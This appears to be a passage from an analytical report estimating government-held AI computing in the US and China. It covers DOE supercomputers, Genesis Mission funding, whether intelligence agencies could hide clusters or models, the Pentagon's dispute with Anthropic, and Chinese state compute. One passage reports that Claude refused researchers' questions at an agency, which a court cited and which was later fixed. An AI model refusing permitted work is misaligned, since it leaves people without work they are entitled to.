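| Total | | | 7.1 | About 101,000 |

With Aurora at its full rating, the total would be about 123,000. Smaller machines, such as Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, would add perhaps another tenth.

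The four machines equal 0.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e that vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The world's stock grew about 2.6-fold in a year, so the share was probably nearer 0.2% by the time Lux opened. OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, 17 times as much as the four machines provide.

How Lux compares with Frontier depends heavily on the unit used. Lux is about a sixth as fast on the Top500 test, but it has more than two thirds of Frontier's H100e with about a tenth as many chips. The department could catch up in AI much more cheaply with machines like Lux than with another El Capitan.

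### What the laboratories run on them

Much of the laboratories' AI work produces narrow models that speed up simulations. A detailed simulation of the hot gas inside a fusion reactor can take weeks. Researchers run it many times with different settings, then train a neural network to predict the results from the settings. The trained network, called a surrogate model, gives an answer thousands to tens of thousands of times faster, according to POWER's *The Genesis Mission*. Engineers can compare many reactor designs in an afternoon, though they still need the full simulation to check any design unlike those in the training data. Brookhaven National Laboratory is building a similar model of the electricity grid that could make power-flow calculations 100 times faster.

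Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that Brookhaven has also trained a model on 300 petabytes of data from its particle collider. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which would take up roughly 130 terabytes as plain text, about 2,300 times less. Raw collider data is far more repetitive than text, so the ratio exaggerates how much a model can learn from it. Still, the department has data from unique instruments, which is a resource AI companies lack.

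No department laboratory appears to have trained a general-purpose frontier model. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) notes that Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer has trained models with a trillion parameters. But Oak Ridge researchers ran those models in 2023 to test how efficiently the machine could train models that large, and they didn't train them on enough text to produce a useful system.

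The department has enough computing power to try training a frontier model. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, the department's El Capitan supercomputer would take about 33 days to perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the compute threshold for a frontier model in mid-2026. Matching the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run, would take about eleven months. If a company has secretly completed a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, El Capitan would need five and a half months to perform a tenth as many.

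Any of these runs would interrupt El Capitan's main use, classified weapons simulation. The laboratories would also need computing for preliminary experiments and staff who had done such runs before. The department may still move towards more general models. In August 2026 it invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

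### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the department's main AI programme. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order calls for a shared platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data. Scientists would use it to train foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks in a field) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The order does not call for the laboratories to build a rival to ChatGPT. Under Secretary for Science Darío Gil, who runs the mission, describes AI as a tool for doing better science.

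The department first awarded $320 million in December 2025, largely to its own laboratories, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). In March 2026 it offered another $293 million to teams from laboratories, universities and companies. It received over 5,000 proposals, MeriTalk reports, and by November it had 297 projects under way. If the first 278 awards shared the $293 million evenly, each was worth roughly $1 million. That amount would not cover one training run like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to Anthropic.

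Around 15 federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion to the mission, as FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports. Gil probably can't direct most of that money. The Defense Department, for example, said in July that it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from a later one, according to the American Institute of Physics. Not all of the money is new. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* finds that most of the Energy Department's own awards come from its regular budget, including money for work that its Office of Science was already funding.

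Companies have added about $2.5 billion, mostly in services. In July 2026 their pledges stood at just over $800 million. By October, 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Microsoft's pledge, for example, includes $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million of engineering and other support, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

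These gifts could matter a good deal to the laboratories. If the whole $2.5 billion went on renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, it would pay for about 114,000 of them for a year, slightly more than the four government machines put together. The real amount of computing must be smaller, because some of the money is for software and engineers, and the companies presumably value their services at their own prices. The laboratories have access to the computing only until the credits run out, and the companies own the hardware and decide which models to offer.

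### Lux, a shared machine

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Lux and contributed $37 million in kind. AMD paid part of the machine's cost and supplied nearly all of its components. The Oak Ridge facility runs Lux for the department. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is one server with eight GPUs), and half of those hours go to the Genesis Mission. Oak Ridge said the rest would be available to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

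The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility describes AMD's half of Lux as paid access for public and private partners, so Lux is partly a commercial cloud on a government site. AMD will use some of its half for development and testing and offer some to others. A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, enough to keep about 40 servers running continuously.

The department controls Lux day to day, and use of the machine is split evenly between public research and paying partners. Ownership is less clear because AMD invested in it. Lux fits the definition of a hybrid holder better than it fits "government". Counting only half of Lux as the government's would lower the total for the four machines by just 5%, to about 96,000 H100e. The half reserved for Genesis would provide about 17 H100e per project if spread evenly over 297 projects.

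The department got a new AI machine, Lux, about a year after the partnership announced it, under a $1 billion deal that also covers a larger successor. Lux was still late. Oak Ridge had planned to install it in early 2026, but StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* described it as still under construction, with the first projects due to start in October. It opened in mid-November.

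### The planned centre at Argonne

A much larger hybrid has been under discussion at Argonne. In October 2025, Nvidia, Oracle and the department announced two machines there, Solstice with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and Equinox with 10,000. Nvidia advertised a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance", or 20,000 trillion operations a second per chip. That matches its rating for 4-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros. In 8-bit arithmetic without that shortcut, the chips are about a quarter as fast, so the two machines would equal about 275,000 H100s rather than the 1.1 million that the advertised figure implies.

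Even so, they would nearly quadruple the department's total. Solstice would also be about the size of the Abilene cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. The announcement scheduled Equinox for the first half of 2026 but, as ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* pointed out, gave no date for Solstice.

In July 2026 Argonne asked industry how to build and pay for a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center" with 100,000 GPUs. It expected the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private finance over 18 months (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Nvidia had agreed to supply GPUs, and Argonne was looking for investors and for customers to reserve capacity. The size, site and supplier match Solstice, so this is probably the same project under a new name, or its replacement.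 If so, Argonne was still looking for the money nine months after the Solstice announcement.

Responses were due by 21 August, and the centre still appears to be a proposal. Equinox may also be late. In November, Oak Ridge called Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for the Genesis Mission. This suggests that Equinox, a machine at Argonne with more than twice Lux's capacity, had not yet opened.

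The department wants outside investors because $6 billion is three quarters of the Office of Science's annual budget of about $8 billion. The four largest corporate spenders together put $6 billion into capital projects in less than three days. Investors will expect something in return. If they took half the computing time, as AMD did with Lux, the government would get the use of about 125,000 H100e from a centre with Blackwell chips, which would still more than double what it has now. The investors might also keep ownership of the hardware, in which case private firms would own the country's largest "government" AI machine.

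The department has two more conventional machines on order. Discovery, the larger successor to Lux at Oak Ridge, is due for delivery in 2028 and will use AMD chips that combine simulation with AI. Doudna, which Dell is building with Nvidia chips for Lawrence Berkeley, was due in 2026. It was probably not yet running at full size that November, because it was not among the twelve fastest machines on the Top500 list. The department has also ordered smaller AI systems for Argonne and two larger machines, Vision and Mission, for Los Alamos.

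### The shortage and the argument over money

Gil has said repeatedly that the government has too little AI computing. In February 2026 he told staff at Brookhaven that the gap between what laboratories and universities could use and what they had was "massive". *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that he made a similar point about federal AI supercomputers at a CSIS event in April. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since he was asking Congress for money, and scientists who don't pay for their computing will always want more. But a total of about 100,000 H100e, much of it used for simulations, supports his claim that the government has little capacity for AI.

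Some physicists object to how the department pays for the mission. Almeida (2026) claims on a company blog that nuclear physics programmes at the laboratories lost about a third of their 2026 budgets to Genesis, even though Congress had kept the department's science funding roughly steady. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

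A blog post is not enough evidence for the one-third figure, but the general complaint is plausible because a new programme funded mostly from a flat budget has to take money from other work. The disagreement may partly be about how to classify spending. Brookhaven's collider model is both nuclear physics and a Genesis project, so an official could count its funding as continued support for physics, while a physicist whose experiment lost a grant would call the same money diverted.

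New money from Congress would ease the conflict, but Congress may not provide much. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office for 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three other offices. As of late November, Congress had not agreed on a final figure, and the laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December.

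## Whether US defence and intelligence agencies hold undisclosed frontier AI

The Department of Energy publishes El Capitan's speed even though the machine's main work is secret. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies publish far less about their computers, so their absence from public lists of models and chip owners is weak evidence that they have nothing.

US defence and intelligence agencies almost certainly have secret adaptations of company models, since a few engineers with a rack of servers can adapt an existing model. It is possible that an agency also has a large secret cluster of AI chips, though one would cost billions of dollars. It is very unlikely that an agency has a secret general-purpose model better than anything the companies have, because building one would take a large cluster, a strong research team and probably training methods that the companies lack.

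### Secrets that agencies have kept before

The best argument for hidden capability comes from cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, showed that in principle a recipient could instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. American academics published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ was two to six years ahead, depending on the step, and did not disclose its work publicly until 1997.

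The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a longer lead over published research, about sixteen years on one method of breaking ciphers, but it wasn't ahead of IBM. In the mid-1970s IBM designed a cipher called DES, which the NSA reviewed and the US government adopted as a standard. Critics suspected that unexplained details of the design hid a weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from the differences between the results. DES resisted this attack unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed DES to withstand it. He said IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, which also knew about the attack.

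In both cases the secret was an idea that needed very little equipment. Cocks later said that he worked out his method in one evening. An agency could be hiding a comparable idea today, such as a way to train models with far less computing power. But AI developers usually run large experiments to find out whether such ideas work. The NSA was also reputedly the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, at a time when few academics studied codes. Governments have no such advantage in AI, since companies hire far more of the field's new PhDs.

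Coppersmith's account suggests that an agency could also get ahead of the public by learning a company's secret and asking the company to keep it. An agency that did this in AI would know no more than the company.

### How large a cluster could an agency hide?

Half of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips, gives a rough scale. The cost and power below are half of what Pilz and colleagues estimated for the whole machine:

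| Requirement for 100,000 similar chips | Amount | Published figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | $3.5 billion | $106.3 billion for US intelligence in fiscal 2024 |
| Power | 150 MW | 65 MW at the NSA's Utah Data Center |
| Computing power | 100,000 H100e | About 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 |

The government could afford the hardware, which would take about 3% of one year's intelligence budget ($76.5 billion for national programmes and $29.8 billion for military ones). A single agency would find it harder. The NSA's 2013 budget was $10.8 billion, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, so the hardware would have cost about a third of that. The NSA could spread the cost over several years, but it would have to tell the intelligence committees in Congress and get their approval. Those committees hear about many programmes that never become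 public, so this requirement doesn't rule out an undisclosed cluster.

Power is a tighter limit. The cluster would need more than twice the capacity of the Utah site. The NSA also planned a computing centre of about 60 MW at Fort Meade, its headquarters in Maryland, but the two sites together still could not power the cluster, and the agency presumably built them for other work. Newer chips would reduce the power needed. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene data centre has 864 H100e for each megawatt its computing equipment draws. At that density, 100,000 H100e would need about 116 MW, and the Utah site could power about 56,000 if the NSA removed all the existing computing equipment there.

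A new site of that size would be hard to hide from researchers, who look for data centres in news reports, building permits and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that large chillers are difficult to conceal. The method is less reliable for smaller sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that sites above 100 MW are more likely to attract reports. An agency could therefore make detection less likely by splitting its cluster among three 50 MW sites, although training one model across all three would be harder than at one.

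Even a good photograph of a data centre doesn't show who uses the chips inside. Developers sometimes keep secret which data centres they rent, according to 404 Media. The easiest place to hide a government cluster may therefore be inside a company's data centre. Amazon has run a Top Secret cloud region for the intelligence agencies since 2014. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, some of it in its classified regions. If Amazon builds all of that, the agencies could have access to Amazon-owned chips drawing several times as much power as the cluster in the table.

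Chip sales wouldn't expose the cluster either. Epoch AI's ownership estimates would place it in the "Other" class, where it would make up only 4% of the roughly 2.4 million H100e left after subtracting the named owners and China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's own chips alone at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, an uncertainty fourteen times the size of the cluster. Epoch AI also reports that Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, six times what the cluster would cost.

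The sales data make a much larger cluster unlikely. A cluster of a million H100 equivalents would take up about 42% of the remainder, and small cloud companies probably own more than half of that remainder. Nvidia, its manufacturers and the firms that assemble servers would also have to keep a much bigger order secret.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could train a frontier model, as measured by compute. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, it would take about two weeks to perform the 5 × 10²⁵ operations needed to meet that measure in mid-2026, and about five months to match Grok 4's training run. No public evidence shows that any agency has built such a cluster, but cost, power needs and chip sales don't rule one out.

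### A secret model ahead of the companies

Matching one known training run wouldn't put an agency in the lead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 17 times as much computing power as the hypothetical cluster. At Colossus's price of $35,000 a chip, a fleet the size of OpenAI's would cost about $61 billion, more than half of the 2024 intelligence budget. An agency with no public customers could manage with less computing power, but even a quarter of OpenAI's fleet would cost $15 billion and use 18% of the chips that Epoch AI can't attribute to a named owner or to China.

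The agencies' purchases are also evidence that they have no better secret model. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model", meaning Anthropic's Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A department with a better model of its own would probably not have relied on Claude alone.

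But agencies keep secrets from one another. The NSA could have a model that ordinary military users never see and still buy commercial models for routine work or to avoid suspicion. The purchases are therefore good evidence about what the military has, but weaker evidence about what the NSA has.

Officials' reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had not been released to the general public, bears more directly on the NSA. In May 2026 Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Finding such flaws is one of the NSA's specialities. If the agency already had a model as good, Mythos should have seemed less significant to officials, though an official protecting that secret might have said the same thing.

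A narrow model would be much easier to hide. A system that breaks codes or sorts intercepted signals could be small, and companies don't have the data to build a rival. The NSA could be years ahead in such systems, as GCHQ was in public-key cryptography, without having general-purpose frontier AI.

### Adapted versions of company models

Some adapted models are publicly known. Anthropic made ClaudeGov, a version of Claude for government. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). Commercial models often decline questions about weapons or hacking, which is inconvenient for analysts who study those subjects.

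A developer can change this behaviour by fine-tuning, training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. Training it on examples of answers to sensitive questions makes it refuse less often, and training it on classified reports could teach it facts that no company has. An agency can fine-tune an open-weight model without telling anyone. It generally needs the developer's help to adapt Claude or ChatGPT, so the developer will know an adapted version exists, though perhaps not what the agency does with it.

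The agencies probably have many undisclosed adaptations of public models. Fine-tuning is cheap, and they have obvious reasons to hide the data they train on and how they use the models. An adapted model could be far better than the public version at a particular job, such as reading a rare dialect. It is unlikely to be much better at reasoning or programming, because most of its general ability comes from the original training.

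The Pentagon's publicly known dealings with frontier AI developers began in earnest in July 2025, when it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). These are small sums for the developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $45 billion by May 2026, and the full value of its contract would be about 0.4% of that. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

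The military uses company models on both unclassified and classified systems. Its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, offered Google's Gemini first and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). On classified networks, the models work inside other software, including Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets.

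A department can have the same model as everyone else and still get less out of it if its systems lack features. One anonymous official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil users couldn't build agents or connect the model to their email. The time comparison is one person's estimate.

The NSA may also see some models before the public does. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the agency to test advanced models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Early testing would show the NSA what a new model can do, but it wouldn't give the agency a copy to keep, and developers can decline to take part.

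### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how much control a customer has over a model it didn't build. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from a summary of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

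Anthropic emphasises two prohibitions, but Michael has said that its terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would affect much more of the Pentagon's work. Claude was already in use on classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the military used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon also used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker.

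Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the government under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under a law that covers manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this broader wording let the court rule this way without finding hostile intent.

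The Pentagon could run Claude on its own secure network, but it needed Anthropic to change how the model behaved. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment. The appeals court still found a risk, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts. Anthropic later fixed the refusals.

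By 10 September, just after the original 180-day period ended, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models, and Michael expected to finish that month. He told Vincent that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Michael had a strong incentive to say the change had gone well, but the department does seem to have replaced a supplier whose model was deeply embedded in its systems, so its dependence on any one company is limited.

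The Pentagon depends much more on the companies as a group than on any one of them. The replacements for Anthropic's models came from other companies, and at least one came with its own restrictions. OpenAI said in July that its defence contracts prohibited mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Those limits look much like the ones the Pentagon rejected from Anthropic. The difference may lie in the exact wording, or in who decides whether a use breaks the rules. If every leading developer insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon could use an open-weight model that is several months behind, or try to force a company to comply.

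On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war activities.

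Other parts of the government are buying more Claude. On 27 October Anthropic announced a deal that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on it. Anthropic said use by federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, but Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* says nobody has independently verified the company's figures.

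## China's state funding and state-held compute

State and company are harder to separate in China than in the United States, where the Pentagon buys AI models from companies it doesn't own, one of which has sued it. The Chinese state owns telecom operators, supercomputers and city computing centres. It also finances funds that buy shares in AI companies, and it has put directors on the boards of private AI companies.

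| Kind of holder | Examples | Who owns or funds it | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central and local government | National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, city computing centres | Ministries, provinces and cities | None near the frontier |
| State-owned enterprises | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | The central government, with minority shares on the stock market | Jiutian (China Mobile) |
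| State-backed laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Mostly public grants | Intern-S1-Pro |
| Private companies | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Founders and investors | Qwen, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi |

Private companies build nearly all of China's leading models. Alibaba released 11 of the country's 30 notable models of 2025. Zhipu is a mixed case because it grew out of Tsinghua University and local governments have bought shares in it.

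China's state-backed laboratories used to be closer to the frontier. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, also co-founded Zhipu, so some of the laboratory's experience passed to a company. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro is now the strongest candidate for a frontier model from a state institute.

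China's state-owned enterprises have more modest AI goals than developers such as DeepSeek. China Daily's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) ranks China Mobile's 35-billion-parameter Jiutian model second in the world among "lightweight" models. China Mobile has also built more than 50 models for particular industries, which it can sell to customers such as factories and hospitals without competing with DeepSeek.

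### Converting exaflops to H100e

China's official statistics give a single national total for "intelligent computing", meaning computing suited to AI. Like the "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership data, this total doesn't separate the state from private companies.

The totals are in exaflops. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, specifies 16-bit arithmetic for the March 2026 total. At that precision, each exaflop equals about 1,010 H100s. Most AI chips, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so this conversion gives a fair estimate of H100e.

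| Holder | Date | Exaflops | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners in China | December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| All owners in China | March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.9 million |
| All owners in China | June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| All owners in China | September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| China Mobile | March 2026 | 92.5 | 94,000 |
| China Telecom | March 2026 | 91 | 92,000 |
| China Unicom | March 2026 | 45 | 46,000 |

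The other national totals come from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) and a Bulgarian report, 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The conversion assumes that these totals also count 16-bit operations. If an agency had counted 8-bit operations, its total would equal half as many H100s.

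The December figure is plausible, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The official total grew 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, about as fast as the world's stock. At the conference 24 Chasa covered, an official predicted nearly 10,000 exaflops by 2030. That would equal about ten million H100s, half of what vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

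### The state telecom operators

China's three big telecom operators together had 228.5 exaflops of computing power in March 2026, according to Ning's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*. That is about 231,000 H100e, more than twice the capacity of the US Department of Energy's four main machines but less than two fifths of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five big American developers, used at the end of 2025. It was about 12% of the Chinese total.

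Even this total overstates what they own. China Mobile's figure includes leased capacity, and China Telecom's includes capacity that others built. Longport, an investment site, put China Telecom's own computing at 43 exaflops in mid-2025, less than half of the company's March 2026 total, though some of the difference must be growth over the nine months.

The operators are moving money from phone networks into computing. China Mobile planned to spend 37.8 billion yuan on computing networks in 2026, 62% more than the year before. China Unicom planned about 17.5 billion yuan, and China Telecom spent about 20 billion in 2025. The total, roughly 75 billion yuan ($11 billion), is less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital projects in a week. It is also less than the private Chinese company Alibaba promised in February 2025, which was at least 380 billion yuan for cloud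 and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year.

China's state-owned telecom companies may not be able to pay for much more computing from their older businesses. China Unicom (2026) reported that its computing investment rose by more than 80% in the first half of 2026, while its net profit fell by 35%.

### Local computing centres and idle chips

Local governments built many computing centres after Beijing launched its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan in 2022. The plan called for data centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheap, to serve customers in the east. Reuters (2025) reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Governments had committed another 12.4 billion by July 2025, mostly in Xinjiang.

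These sums total 39.5 billion yuan, or about $5.5 billion, which would buy about 160,000 H100e at the price per chip that xAI paid for Colossus. The real number could be lower because some of the money was spent on buildings, or higher because companies backed by local governments may buy chips without publishing a tender.

Much of this capacity sits idle. Four people told Reuters that utilisation was around 20% to 30%. The official national figure for June 2026 is much higher, at 71.4%, but it measures the share of racks (the cabinets that hold servers) in use across all of China's data centres. A rack full of idle chips may count as in use, and many racks contain no AI chips.

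Local officials wanted growth and expected other parts of the state to be the customers. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments tended to build without considering market demand. The electricity savings were also smaller than they seemed. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick, cites an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5% of the three-year cost of a large AI data centre, because the chips and the building cost so much more.

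Some centres also have the wrong chips. In November 2026 Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, criticised local-government-backed companies for buying mid-range and low-end chips that could not keep up with new models. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) cites both that commentary and a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that older data centres often cannot house AI servers without a costly refit. China can therefore have empty data centres and still be short of AI computing.

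The state still owns its idle chips and could use them in an emergency. But a large training run needs thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them. The local centres are far apart, and many combine Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different software. The centres would be more useful for running finished models, since each can answer requests separately.

Beijing is trying to link the centres through a national platform, which had connected about 72% of the country's intelligent computing by March 2026, according to CGTN. But connection doesn't give the state control over what the chips do. At the end of 2025 the platform monitored 1,129 sites but could assign work to only 110 exaflops, Global Times reported. That was 7% of the national total, or about 111,000 H100e. Officials want a standard connection for public computing nationwide by 2028.

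The central government has also limited new building. Since March 2025 the state planning agency has banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects and scrutinised larger ones more closely. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes a requirement that data centres reach 60% utilisation. Even so, in July 2026 the agency cited estimates that all owners together would invest 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) in computing networks from 2026 to 2030. That is roughly $120 billion a year, about a sixth of what the four American companies planned for 2026.

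The operators' 231,000 H100e and the 160,000 that might have been bought through local procurement add up to about 390,000, a fifth of China's official total in March 2026. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It counts leased chips as the operators' own, and it omits military computers, the state laboratories and other state-owned enterprises. Even so, a fifth is far more than the US government's share of American compute, though 390,000 H100e is only about 2% of the world's stock.

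### LineShine

The Chinese state also owns the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. It was the first Chinese machine to lead since 2017, and it still led in November (TOP500, 2026). Lu Yutong, a professor at the state-run Sun Yat-sen University, led the design team, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026).

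The TOP500 test measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, according to *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on the machine. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists each processor at 240 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The calculation for the whole machine is:

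22,680 × 2 × 240 trillion ≈ 10.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Dividing by the H100's 989 trillion gives about 11,000 H100s. The table compares LineShine with three other public machines. The 16-bit speeds for the two European machines come from *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

| Machine | TOP500 rank | 64-bit test (exaflops) | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Equivalent H100s at 16-bit |
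|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2.198 | 10.9 | 11,000 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2 | 1.809 | 44 | 44,000 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 5 | 1.000 | 23.3 | 23,600 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 10 | 0.435 | 10.6 | 10,800 |

LineShine is five times as fast as Alps on the TOP500 test but hardly any faster at 16-bit arithmetic. El Capitan, which ranks second on the TOP500, is four times as fast as LineShine at 16-bit arithmetic.

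The difference comes from the processors. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, to which its designers added units for the matrix arithmetic that AI needs. These processors are about four times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 64-bit, whereas El Capitan's chips are about 16 times as fast. LineShine was also weaker on a second test, which lets machines do most of the work at lower precision and then correct the errors. It came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

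LineShine rates higher under Epoch AI's definition of H100e, which accepts 8-bit whole numbers as well as 8-bit decimals. Its processors are unusually fast with whole numbers, each performing 960 trillion operations a second, which brings the machine to about 22,000 H100e. That figure may be fair for running finished models, but developers rarely train large models in 8-bit whole numbers.

At 40% of its 16-bit peak, LineShine would need about four and a half months to reach the mid-2026 compute threshold for a frontier model, and more than three and a half years to match Grok 4. The 40% figure might be optimistic, because developers have much less experience training large language models on processors like these.

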